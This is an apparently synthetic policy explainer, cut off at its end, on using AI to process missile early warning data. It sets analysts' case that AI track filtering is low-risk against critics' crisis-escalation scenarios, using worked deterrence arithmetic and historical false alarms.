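# AI in missile early warning and radar data processing: where it is judged low-risk and where it may destabilise a crisis

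## How missile warning works, and what crisis stability means

Missile early warning systems use satellites and radars to detect and report missile launches before the missiles arrive. The United States and the Soviet Union both built large ones during the Cold War. These systems are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems through which leaders learn of an attack and control nuclear forces. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites estimates that American NC3 comprises more than 200 systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

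Much of the work in a warning system is sorting missiles from the many other hot or fast-moving things its sensors detect, then working out where the missiles are heading and whether to alert anyone. Software has done a large share of this for decades, and militaries now want artificial intelligence (AI) to do more of it. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, told Congress that AI was "central" to modernising nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). He added that human judgement would remain the final authority on nuclear use.

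### One launch, step by step

Most of the public detail concerns the American system. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) launched at North America from a silo in Eurasia would land about 30 minutes later, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate investigation that describes the whole warning chain. A missile from a submarine could arrive sooner.

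A satellite detects the launch first, shortly after ignition. The US Space Based Infrared System collects only infrared light, which a burning rocket motor emits in large amounts. According to C4ISRNET's *How the Space Force foiled an Iranian missile attack* (2021), the system had four satellites in geosynchronous orbit and two more sensors on satellites whose elongated orbits cover the poles. Each geosynchronous satellite carries a scanner that monitors the Earth continuously and a more accurate "starer" that crews can point at a region of concern. The system compares the heat signature with those of earlier launches, and software joins successive detections into a track, the presumed path of one object.

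The track then appears on screens at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, and an alert tone sounds. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning* describes a crew of about half a dozen working on each track. They check the object's trajectory and developing profile, a second experienced operator has to agree, and they report the missile's class and where it is going. The crews get a lot of practice. By the squadron commander's count, they had recorded about 1,000 missiles in 2020.

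The whole process takes between seconds and a few minutes, though the Space Force keeps the exact figures secret. When Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq in January 2020, they were in the air for about six minutes, and the crew issued its warning within half the time its rules allowed.

The warning goes by data link and telephone to the Missile Warning Center at Cheyenne Mountain, also in Colorado. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes the 2011 rules for this step, some of which may have changed since. In peacetime, an operator reporting a theatre missile (a shorter-range missile fired within a region, like Iran's) had to take two actions, such as pressing the release button twice, before the message went out. In a crisis, the site commander could reduce this to one action.

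Several minutes after the satellite detects it, our ICBM comes into view of ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain. These track the object itself, whether or not its motor is still burning, and compute where it will land. Dual phenomenology means confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. Glare from the sun can look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor but gives a radar nothing to track. Space debris can look like a missile on radar but has no burning motor for an infrared sensor to detect. If each kind of sensor were wrong once in 100 cases, and for unrelated reasons, both would be wrong at once in only one case in 10,000. This calculation doesn't hold if a single cause can produce errors in both, or if the error arises after their data have been combined.

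Accounts differ on how strictly the United States applies the rule. Saltini and colleagues write that the system raises an alert only when two independent sensor systems detect the threat. An Air Force officer, writing in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985), described a looser version that allowed no significant action until a second source confirmed the first, unless one source gave early and substantial evidence. The looser version better fits the chain Hart and Goldwater described, in which satellite data alone were enough to get officers on the telephone.

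Those officers decide whether the launch is an attack. For North America, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, makes that judgement. In 1980 the procedure involved up to three conference calls. The first, a missile display conference, linked the duty officers at four command posts. In 1979 they held 1,544 of these for routine reasons and 78 for detections that might have threatened North America. If the NORAD commander thought a threat possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to help forces survive. Hart and Goldwater found four of those in 1979 and the first half of 1980. The last call, the missile attack conference, would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

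The president has whatever is left of the half-hour to decide how to respond. One option is launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons on a report of incoming missiles, before any has landed. A country might choose this because the first impacts could destroy much of what it needs in order to respond. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine missiles alone could knock out a large part of the ground-based sensors and command posts, leaving the country dependent on whatever had survived, mostly by getting airborne. Launch on warning can't be reversed, unlike earlier precautions such as starting bomber engines.

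### Three mistakes that share a name

People use "false alarm" for errors at quite different points in this chain.

The earliest error is a false track, in which software mistakes aurora, solar glare or interference for the path of a missile. If an operator examines the track and rejects it, the error goes no further.

A false launch report, in the official definition that Hayes reproduces, is a released report of a missile event that did not occur or did not meet the criteria for release. The site must cancel it at once. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* recounts that the radar registered it as a submarine-launched missile and that a threat assessment conference followed.

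A false attack warning is the claim that the country is under attack when it is not, and it can arise even when every track and every launch report is correct. In March 1980 Soviet forces fired submarine-launched missiles from the Kuril Islands as a training exercise. The missiles were real and the sensors tracked them. But early in a flight the system can only project a range of possible impact points, which GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit by Congress's investigative office, calls a "threat fan". One fan took in Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to a White House memo that the National Security Archive holds. Officers convened a threat assessment conference and ended it five minutes later, once they had established that the missiles would land in Kamchatka. (The memo mentions two missiles, the Senate report four.)

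A false attack warning can also appear when no sensor has detected anything. In November 1979 someone inadvertently fed simulated data into NORAD's live computers, which then showed a mass raid. In June 1980 a faulty chip in a communications device replaced some of the zeros in a "missiles launched" field with twos. Better sorting of infrared data would not have prevented either warning. When someone promises that AI will reduce false alarms, it therefore matters whether they mean alarms caused by misread sensor data, by simulated data in live computers or by faulty hardware.

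The opposite error is a missed detection, in which a real missile goes unreported. A more sensitive system misses fewer missiles but produces more false tracks. According to the 2011 rules, operators can adjust this balance but can never reduce anomalous reports to zero. For theatre missiles, commanders want speed and accept more false reports, since troops who take shelter unnecessarily lose very little. For warning of a nuclear attack on the homeland, the rules require "unambiguous" information, an expectation Hayes considers "often misleading if not delusional". The same satellites serve both jobs, but the recent successes against Iranian missiles were all in theatre warning, which tolerates more false reports.

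### Old automation and new

Computers have processed NORAD's warning data since the Cheyenne Mountain complex opened in 1966. GAO reported that by 1981 one set of computers routed every message between NORAD and its sensors, and another received, processed and displayed the warnings. A few years later, sensors were sending launch data to NORAD automatically, and radars were computing predicted impact points themselves. Hart and Goldwater said the country could not provide missile warning without computers, but insisted that trained people judged the data at every step. Today, according to Saltini and colleagues, software classifies the initial alerts and escalates them when the data cross preset thresholds.

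Missile warning systems have been automated for about as long as they have existed, but the kind of software is changing. The debate covers three kinds, often all called "AI".

Fixed-rule software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. A warning rule might raise an alert if the heat source is brighter than a set level and the object follows a ballistic path. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, call such systems "first wave" AI and note that nuclear operations have used them for decades. These systems are reliable in predictable settings but often perform poorly in novel ones. When one makes an error, an engineer can read the rules it followed.

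Machine learning programs learn their rules from examples. After training on thousands of labelled infrared recordings, a program can learn to estimate the probability, say 97 per cent, that the plume in a new recording belongs to a particular type of missile. It can do only that task. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that there is no large collection of data on real nuclear attacks, so developers would have to train on simulated data. This is a bigger problem for software meant to recognise an attack than for software meant to recognise a launch, because there are hundreds of real launches every year. Horowitz also notes that the most famous false alarm, the Soviet one of 1983, did not involve machine learning.

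Language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of text and can summarise and reason over many sources at once. In the case of our ICBM, a language model could read the track alongside intelligence reports, the other side's exercise schedule and the morning's news, and write that the launch is probably a test. Such a sentence interprets events, unlike a track or a percentage attached to a plume.

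It is hard to tell from outside how far language models have been integrated into NC3. Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge AI is under way, and point to the work of OpenAI and Anthropic with the US nuclear weapons laboratories and the agency that oversees them. This is weak evidence about warning systems, because neither company's arrangement puts a language model into warning operations. OpenAI's lets cleared researchers try its models on advanced research tasks, including nuclear scenarios, and Anthropic's evaluates how a model performs in the nuclear domain and what risks it poses there.

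### Crisis stability

Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis feels pressure to strike first. War can still happen, but only if somebody deliberately chooses it, a point Horowitz makes about the broader idea of strategic stability. Crisis stability depends mainly on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Horowitz and colleagues quote the strategist Thomas Schelling, who considered a nuclear balance stable only if neither side, by striking first, could destroy the other's ability to strike back.

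For example, suppose North and South have 100 missiles each, all in silos whose positions the other side knows, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 80 of the other's missiles. If North strikes first, South retaliates with its remaining 20 missiles. If North waits and South strikes first, all 100 of South's missiles hit North. Let *p* be North's estimate of the chance that South is about to attack. If North waits, an average of 100 × *p* missiles will hit it, compared with 20 if it strikes first. Striking first therefore means fewer expected hits on North once *p* exceeds 20/100, or one in five.

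On an ordinary day *p* is close to zero and neither side is tempted to strike first. In a bad crisis it might already be one in ten when a warning of attack arrives. South's leaders are making the same calculation, and they raise their own estimate because they know North is making it too.

If all the missiles were instead on submarines that neither side could find, a first strike by North would destroy nothing, and North would face 100 missiles in return. The threshold would rise from one in five to certainty, so North could wait out the same false warning. Real leaders weigh far more than missile counts, but the example shows that the threshold depends on how well the forces would survive, while the warning system's reports change *p*.

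Launch on warning can make a surprise attack less likely, because South would gain very little from one if it believes that North would fire its silo missiles before they could be hit. But it also makes North depend on the warning being right, since a false alarm could lead North to launch by mistake. Warning can also calm a crisis. A leader who trusts the system to report a real attack has less reason to act on rumour, and *p* falls when the system shows no attack.

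Software that forms tracks, scores plumes or summarises reports does not decide whether to fire anything. In the American chain, several people stand between its output and the president, who alone can order a launch. But the software helps shape what those people believe is happening in the few minutes when that matters most, so limiting AI to processing warning data may not be enough to make it safe.

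## The case that AI for processing warning data is low-risk

Many analysts regard AI in warning software as low-risk, even though they accept that the software shapes what officers and leaders believe. Some expect AI to make nuclear war less likely. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021), one of the most detailed assessments, examines the possible uses of AI in nuclear forces one at a time. It was written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Jill Hruby had directed Sandia National Laboratories, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, so the paper is partly an insider's view.

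### What Hruby and Miller judged low-risk

Hruby and Miller divided uses of AI within NC3 into four groups: reliable communication, early warning, decision support and automated retaliatory launch. Their summary describes AI for communication and decision support as "relatively low risk" and likely stabilising. Communication covers software that spots cyberattacks on the network or reroutes messages when a link goes down. Decision support covers software that assembles a picture of the situation and lays out possible responses.

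Hruby and Miller reject automated retaliatory launch, in which a machine would fire nuclear weapons after detecting an attack. They note that two military educators, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, want the United States to build an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" because a modern attack might leave too little time for anything slower.

Hruby and Miller assess early warning separately from the uses they call low-risk, and their assessment depends on the sensors. They write that with today's satellites and radars, AI is "likely stabilizing if the risks are managed". It could combine data faster and help distinguish a nuclear missile from a decoy or a natural phenomenon.

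Hruby and Miller are much less comfortable with AI that processes data from large new sensor networks. Sensors good enough to follow a missile through its whole flight could also guide interceptors towards it, and imaging satellites could find mobile launchers before they fire. China and North Korea rely on mobile launchers to keep their second-strike capability. If they thought the launchers could no longer be hidden, they might build more missiles or adopt launch on warning. Hruby and Miller conclude that a network able to do both jobs "could be seriously destabilizing".

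The paper supports adding AI to existing sensors provided that someone manages the risks, which is a narrower claim than "AI in early warning is low-risk". In 2021 Hruby and Miller thought nobody could fully manage those risks yet. They wanted AI whose reasoning operators could follow, and procedures for validating it, and said that neither existed.

### The argument and its premises

Different supporters emphasise different points. Put together, their case runs like this:

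1. Sorting sensor data is a narrow task, and engineers can test how well software does it.
2. The software produces a sorted list, which a person reads and can reject.
3. Other sensors check the result.
4. The people who do the sorting now get tired and make mistakes too.
5. Better warning makes leaders less afraid of a surprise attack.

If all of that is right, AI in this role should lower the risk of nuclear war, or at worst leave it roughly unchanged.

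The claim about testing is the most solid. Hruby and Miller give the example of software that compares an infrared signature with those of earlier launches from the same place. Crews usually learn within the hour whether a missile flew, so the software's answer can be checked, and every launch the Buckley crews record can serve as another test case. Data are scarcer for new or seldom-tested missiles, and Hruby and Miller expect developers to fill the gaps with simulations of rocket combustion. They found little real data of any kind for hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre in flight and which ground radars detect late. Developers can therefore judge with some confidence how well a program recognises a familiar ICBM, but they can be much less sure how it would handle a weapon that has flown only a few times.

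How much protection a person reading the list provides depends on how a country arranges its warning system. At Buckley, the two-person check comes before any report goes out, so a mistaken label goes no further if the crew catches it. In Russia, according to Hruby and Miller, the system automatically warns the leadership when it registers a launch. The duty officer reports through a separate channel and can argue that the warning is an error and should go no further, but the warning is already on its way while the officer makes that argument. The software's design also matters. A filter that moves doubtful tracks to the bottom of the screen, rather than deleting them, leaves a real missile where someone might still see it.

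Supporters of AI in early warning most often ask that its output be checked against other sensors. In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Higgins (2025) supports this use of AI provided decision-makers can always compare its conclusions with independent sources. Higgins also suggests running several algorithms trained on different data, so that one bad dataset can't cause errors in all of them, and ensuring that the warning system can still work with the AI switched off.

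This safeguard, like dual phenomenology, is much less effective if one AI takes in the data from every sensor. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) considers NORAD's false attack warning of November 1979, which came from simulated data. Somebody had to look outside the data to see that it was false, because a realistic exercise contains all the sensor data a real attack would produce. Lin therefore thinks an AI whose job was to integrate that data would "almost certainly" have reported a real attack.

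The safeguard also conflicts with a benefit that supporters hope for, which is more warning time. Hruby and Miller suggest that AI could predict a missile's path from satellite data before any radar detects it, and that an alert could go out then, with confirmation to follow. Leaders would have more time, but they would receive the alert before the check that makes it trustworthy.

Horowitz points out that tired, angry or undertrained people make deadly mistakes, and that relying on them less might improve performance. The 1979 alarm began with a person's mistake. This argument for AI holds if operators make fewer serious errors with the software than without it, even if the software is imperfect. Experiments can measure whether they do.

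The last premise is that AI could make nuclear-armed states less fearful. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Scharre and Depp, 2024), published in War on the Rocks, argues that AI, properly implemented, could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and detection and by making second-strike forces more resilient. Both would reduce the pressure to strike first. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025), an essay for the British think tank Chatham House, adds that AI could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate. But it warns that a false alarm from an AI system would increase the danger, and that a system trained on other kinds of crisis could misread a nuclear one.

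*The Unavoidable Technology* (2021), by nuclear policy experts Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, also supports this view, arguing that AI can strengthen nuclear stability. Hruby and Miller describe two of Cox and Williams's proposals. One would ban or limit fully autonomous nuclear-armed weapons that nobody can recall or redirect in a crisis. The other would make emerging technologies such as AI a standing item in the yearly talks on nuclear issues among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The first proposal depends on whether people can still reverse an action. A mistaken track meets that test because an operator can discard it, but only until a leader acts on it.

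### Would a military use software that doesn't work?

Horowitz also argues that militaries have their own incentives to be careful with AI. "Most important, militaries want their systems to work," he writes. Many warnings about AI and nuclear weapons assume instead that states will foolishly hand early warning to poorly tested software. Armed forces test equipment before they use it, and in the United States the difficulty of validating AI is one of the main things delaying its adoption. Commanders also like to control their most destructive weapons, and leaders like to keep their options open in a crisis. Militaries therefore have reason to keep people involved and to train them not to trust the machine too much.

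Militaries want secure computers, yet their networks are full of known weaknesses, which suggests they might deploy flawed AI too. Horowitz argues that they have more reason to hold back an algorithm with poor training data, because it can fail with no enemy involved, while a vulnerable network works well until someone hacks it.

This argument is persuasive about handing early warning over to a machine completely, which is mostly what Horowitz has in mind, but less so about smaller steps. Hruby and Miller report that in February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who headed both US Northern Command and NORAD, told Congress that missile detection should move from a human "in the loop" to a human "on the loop". This means that the system would carry on while a person supervises, instead of waiting for a person to act. O'Shaughnessy wanted to give up some control over detection, though not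 over weapons, to gain speed, and he was the officer responsible for judging whether North America was under attack.

The argument also assumes that a military can tell whether its software works. Horowitz himself describes an early period in the life of many technologies when people overestimate how well the technology works. During such a period, a military that wants a reliable system could buy an unreliable one without realising it. States that doubt their second-strike capability have more reason to take that chance, and Horowitz expects dangerous uses of AI to be more likely among them than among states confident of theirs. He acknowledges that nobody yet has the evidence to settle how AI will affect stability.

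### Lin's six conditions

Lin offers a way of judging individual uses without first deciding whether AI is good or bad for nuclear stability in general. A use is less risky, he argues, the more of these conditions it meets:

- Mistakes have small consequences.
- Companies are pursuing something similar commercially, so there is experience to draw on.
- People have enough time to review the output.
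- Someone can check the output against a clear truth.
- The rest of the system still works if the AI fails.
- There is an independent way to contain the worst failure.

Lin doesn't think these can be added up into a score, because they measure different things. His example of a safer use is predictive maintenance, where software estimates when a part will fail so that crews can replace it just beforehand. A wrong estimate is usually an inconvenience, and the crew soon finds out whether the part was worn.

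Lin doesn't apply the conditions to filtering tracks, but they are easy to apply. There is a clear right answer to check the output against. The old fixed-rule software can keep running alongside the new program, and a second kind of sensor can contain many of the errors. Commercial experience is only partly relevant, since many firms sort satellite images but hardly any need to recognise an ICBM. Time is the weak point, because crews have between seconds and a few minutes. The consequences of a mistake also vary, since a false track in a calm period takes up a little of the crew's attention, but during a crisis it could set off a conference call among people who already expect an attack.

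The case that AI is low-risk is therefore reasonable for filtering tracks, though weaker than for maintenance, and poor for working out what an adversary intends. Lin calls judgements about intent "inherently risky" for AI because nobody can check them against a clear truth. A crew learns whether it classified a missile correctly when the missile lands, but nobody gets a similar answer about what the other side's leaders were thinking.

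### Ranking the uses

*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut et al., 2023), a study by the research organisation CNA for the US State Department, sorts uses of AI by whether they would raise nuclear risk, lower it, or do either depending on circumstances. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits, but wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate.

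The table lists six uses from least to most risky. No single analyst ranks all six, so the order combines the judgements of several.

| Use | Risk analysts assign | Where they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment fault detection | Low. Lin treats predictive maintenance as a safer place to gain experience. | McDonnell and colleagues list maintenance of nuclear forces among the uses with uncertain effects. |
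| Track filtering | Low to moderate. Hruby and Miller expect AI with today's sensors to be stabilising if the risks are managed. | Messmer and Higgins see similar benefits but stress false alarms about attacks. |
| Sensor fusion | Moderate. Hruby and Miller favour it with existing sensors and urge caution with new ones. | Lin thinks an AI integrating all the warning data would have been fooled in 1979. |
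| Inferring intent | High, according to Lin. | Hruby and Miller rate tools for understanding a situation as relatively low risk, and Peters wants AI to study escalation. |
| Recommending a response | High, according to Lin, because mistakes could have far-reaching consequences. | Hruby and Miller call decision support relatively low risk. McDonnell and colleagues call its effect uncertain. |
| Automated launch | Highest. Hruby and Miller say states should avoid it. | Lowther and McGiffin argue for it. |

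Analysts agree most about the two ends of the table. They disagree most about using AI to recommend a response, which Lin places near the dangerous end and Hruby and Miller group with communications. This is partly because Lin worries about advice that nobody can check, while Hruby and Miller have in mind a tool that might steer leaders away from nuclear use, for instance by showing that no massive attack is under way during a panic on social media. Hruby and Miller also acknowledge the danger of wrong analysis and excessive trust. When they compare all the uses side by side, they say that decision support, like early warning, needs close study, which is more cautious than the wording of their summary.

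The disagreement about maintenance arises because McDonnell and colleagues were asking how improved forces would affect nuclear risk overall, which they thought would depend on who used the AI and for what. If software that schedules part replacements keeps more of one side's missiles ready to fire, a rival might not welcome it, even if the software never makes a mistake.

### What Strategic Command wants

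Strategic Command is responsible for the integrity of the whole American warning system, while US Space Command runs the sensors and the Missile Warning Center. Strategic Command's commanders have said a good deal about AI, but mostly about uses other than sorting tracks.

TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) collects several of these statements. In November 2024 General Cotton said he wanted AI to make his command more efficient with ISR products (reports on what other forces are doing) and with tracking the status of his own forces, which are fairly mild ambitions. He promised that his headquarters would never have a "WOPR", the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*. But in the same talk he said that if the president asked how to carry out an order, he would much rather come back with options in a couple of minutes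 than in a couple of hours. The month before, he had said the command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools". Helping to draw up options belongs near the bottom of the table, even if a person chooses among them.

Other officers described more modest uses at a 2025 conference that TWZ attended. Major General Ty Neuman, a planner at the Air Force's nuclear command, wanted AI to pick the fastest and most secure route for a message from the president to the forces. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using it to predict maintenance needs. Neuman acknowledged that AI is only as good as its data, and that if the data were corrupted, there would be no way to tell whether the output was right. He proposed keeping a human in the loop to address this.

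In his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll*, Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, supported adding "non-traditional" sensors to the warning system to make its warnings more accurate. His answer doesn't mention AI, but Hruby and Miller expect that people would struggle to process the extra data in time without it. Their favourable verdict covered only AI used with current sensors. The extra sensors may well improve warning, but they would move the system towards the arrangement Hruby and Miller were least sure about.

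### How far adoption had gone by 2026

As far as outsiders can tell, the Pentagon has not gone very far in adopting AI for nuclear uses. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that these uses were "clearly taking a back seat" there. Work continued on some of them, such as cybersecurity for NC3, but the department was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran.

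GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports Correll telling an intelligence conference that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would, and that the United States should combine data from space sensors and intelligence sources to detect threats better. He sounds dissatisfied with how quickly the country puts new technology into use, saying it was "not where we need to be yet". Programmes often fail to mature, and agencies keep their data to themselves.

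There is little evidence about AI in missile warning specifically. Hruby and Miller cite reports that NORAD was working with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, on Pathfinder, an AI system that would combine military, commercial and government sensor data. Higgins writes that AI already plays a role in early warning, but gives the example of software that monitors airspace and tracks threats there. Lin cites a 2023 Pentagon announcement of such a system for the skies over Washington. Spotting an aircraft near a city uses different sensors from recognising an ICBM launch, and there is much more everyday data for it. None of these accounts identifies a machine learning program that filters tracks in the American missile warning chain today. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is entering NC3, and they may still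 be right, since much of this work is secret.

Even though the Pentagon gives nuclear AI low priority, AI-processed information may still reach the people who judge a warning. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that many networks and sensors outside NC3 feed into the nuclear enterprise or could do so. In 2020 General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that NC3 and the military's new network for commanding conventional forces would have to inform each other. Hruby and Miller warn that such a link could carry a wrong analysis from the conventional side to the nuclear side. An intelligence summary written with AI for a conventional war could then reach an officer at NORAD even if no one had started a nuclear AI project.

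Outsiders know less about Russia and China. Hruby and Miller report that Russia has announced plans to use AI in an upgrade of its National Defense Control Center, the Moscow command post that gathers information on adversaries' moves and advises senior officers on how to respond. China doesn't disclose how its warning system works. Studies that Hruby and Miller cite suggest that China wants better warning because it worries about missing a real attack.

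## The case that even limited AI can destabilise a crisis

Critics of AI in warning systems think it can be dangerous even when it is far removed from the launch decision. The NORAD commander and the president base their judgments on information that software has already sorted, and neither has time to check the raw infrared data. If that information is wrong, or accurate but misleading, even careful reasoning can lead them to a disastrous conclusion.

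### Why distance may not help

James Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, expects people to stay in charge of strategic decisions for the foreseeable future, but thinks AI will still influence them. Even tools meant only to support people, including early warning systems, feed into the calculations leaders use to make decisions about war. Johnson doesn't regard such tools as destabilising in themselves, and he accepts that they could prevent some false warnings caused by tired or biased people. He worries more that an officer with a clear answer from a machine may act with misplaced confidence when the situation calls for caution.

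Johnson cites a Cold War precedent in VRYAN, a Soviet computer program meant only to notify leaders if the United States was about to strike first. The data that went into it were often biased, and the results made the Kremlin more afraid of an American first strike.

In a 2025 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer explain how this can happen even with people involved at every stage. They think AI raises the risk of escalation less by removing people than by "undermining the conditions needed to exercise human input" between collecting intelligence and making a decision. The layout of a screen or the wording of a summary can lead a reader towards an escalatory conclusion even if the software makes no recommendation. The paper concentrates on AI in conventional forces, so it supports the case about missile warning only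 indirectly. The two areas do overlap, because American early warning satellites detect conventional attacks as well as nuclear ones.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and Herbert Lin, who proposed the six conditions for safer uses of AI, doubt that accurate data would be enough. In their 2026 essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, they argue that ordinary human fallibility, amplified by machines, could be enough to cause a catastrophe. One weakness they describe is "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims.

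The evidence comes from a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults, who read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner. Support for the strike was 31.6 per cent when it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 per cent when it would kill 2 million. When respondents later saw both strikes side by side, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent.

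Those respondents weren't leaders, they had no warning of an attack, and no AI was involved, so the experiment can't show how AI would affect a president. It does show that people given accurate figures can choose differently depending on how someone arranges the options. This is a concern for software that prepares briefings or lists of responses, but much less so for software that labels rocket plumes.

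Leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they are reading. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, wrote for the Arms Control Association in September 2025 that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state meant to put AI directly into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). But he considered it "all but certain" that AI would enter the neighbouring intelligence and conventional systems.

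### A crisis, step by step

Slovic and Lin begin a hypothetical exercise with an AI that correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, which a worried official reads as possible preparation. A crisis between North and South, the two countries with 100 missiles each, could start in a similar way.

As before, a surprise attack by either side would destroy 80 of the other's missiles. This time, half of each side's missiles are on mobile launchers, which are kept in peacetime in garrisons where a strike could hit them. The two countries are in a border dispute, and each estimates a 2 per cent chance that the other is about to attack.

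In a hypothetical scenario, South starts its yearly missile exercise, and crews and support vehicles gather at its garrisons. North's software detects this correctly and reports that activity is the highest in ten years. Its summary doesn't mention the exercise, because South's training calendar is in a different database. A duty officer concludes that South may be preparing to attack. An analyst who knows the calendar could end the crisis at this point with one phone call, and South could have prevented it by announcing the exercise.

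**North's precaution.** Nobody makes the call, and North's commanders order their mobile launchers out of garrison. This is sensible if an attack might be coming, and they can easily recall the launchers. A commander could still choose a less alarming precaution or tell South what is moving and why. But the milder precaution may protect fewer missiles, and explaining the move would reveal to a possible attacker what North has noticed.

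South's satellites detect North's launchers leaving their garrisons. Its software, trained on how those garrisons look on ordinary days, marks the change as consistent with preparation for an attack. The activity is unusual, but the software has no data on South's own forces, so it can't connect North's move with the exercise. Someone in South has to ask whether North is simply reacting. The analysts who watch North may not know how the exercise looks from outside, so the question probably has to come from a senior officer who sees both the exercise and North's response.

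How easily the software raises the alarm depends partly on which error its owners fear more. According to Johnson, Chinese planners prioritise avoiding a missed nuclear attack, while the United States generally prioritises avoiding false alarms.

South prepares its own launchers to leave, and North's officers believe this shows they were right about the exercise. Suppose they think the exercise and the launcher preparations are each four times as likely if South is planning to attack as if it isn't. They began by putting the chance of attack at 2 per cent, or odds of 1 to 49. The exercise raised the odds to 4 to 49, or about 7.5 per cent, and the launcher preparations raise them to 16 to 49, or about 25 per cent. That is above the one-in-five threshold at which striking first means fewer expected hits on North.

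The second multiplication is a mistake. South prepared its launchers because North had moved its own, and a peaceful but frightened South would have done the same. The new activity is therefore almost no evidence of an attack, and North's estimate should have stayed near 7.5 per cent. North in effect counted its own alert as evidence about South, and South can make the same mistake about North.

A direct call between the leaders would help most at this point, because they could explain what each side had done and stand down together. Engineers could also give the software data on their own side's movements. This would help the software recognise when the other side was reacting to those movements, but would also connect two previously separate sets of systems.

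Moving the launchers also has a calming effect once it is finished. With all 50 of South's mobile missiles hidden, a strike by North would destroy only 40 missiles, all in silos, and leave 60. North's threshold would rise from 20 per cent to 60 per cent. The most dangerous period is the few hours before the launchers are hidden, when North's commanders believe they are about to lose their chance to destroy them.

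During those hours, sun glare produces a false track on North's screens. On an ordinary day the crew would discard it, but they have been told to expect an attack. Johnson cites the political scientist Robert Jervis's point that people under pressure read unusual events as threatening even when the adversary's behaviour hasn't changed. The crew can still reject the track. If they don't, senior officers can wait several minutes for the radars, and North's leader can refuse to fire until something lands.

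That last choice is always available, but it is harder to make if the country's plans rely on launch on warning. SIPRI notes that Russia and the United States keep forces ready to launch within minutes. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which would leave more time for someone to discover the mistake. Requiring several people to authorise a launch would also help.

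### What AI adds

In this crisis the software makes only one outright error, the false track at the end. Everything before that is accurate detection followed by bad inference, so a better classifier would have helped very little. But the same crisis could have happened with human analysts and paper files. It is an argument against AI in particular only if AI makes such mistakes more likely or harder to correct.

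Critics suggest several ways that even limited AI might destabilise a crisis. Software can watch every garrison all the time, so it will report more unusual activity than a few analysts would, and most unusual activity is harmless. Its reports also arrive faster, which leaves less time to check each one before the next. Readers may also fail to notice what is missing from a fluent summary. The summary in the example doesn't mention that the training calendar was unavailable, which an analyst might have pointed out. These mechanisms are plausible, but a well-designed system could counter each of them, for instance by listing the sources it didn't have.

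AI could also make it easier for a third party to start a crisis between two states. In one of Johnson's scenarios, a third party posts false satellite images of State A's nuclear launchers moving suspiciously. State B can't tell whether the images are genuine, the public demands a response, and State B escalates because it believes it is under attack. Johnson acknowledges that the scenario could end differently if software exposed the fake or State A reassured State B through diplomats.

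Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, describes a real case of a nuclear-armed state reacting to false information. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The minister was fooled without any AI, and a public denial by Israel's defence ministry was enough to correct the mistake. Missile warning systems don't take their data from news sites, so the episode is better evidence of how leaders react than of how sensors fail.

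### Normal accidents

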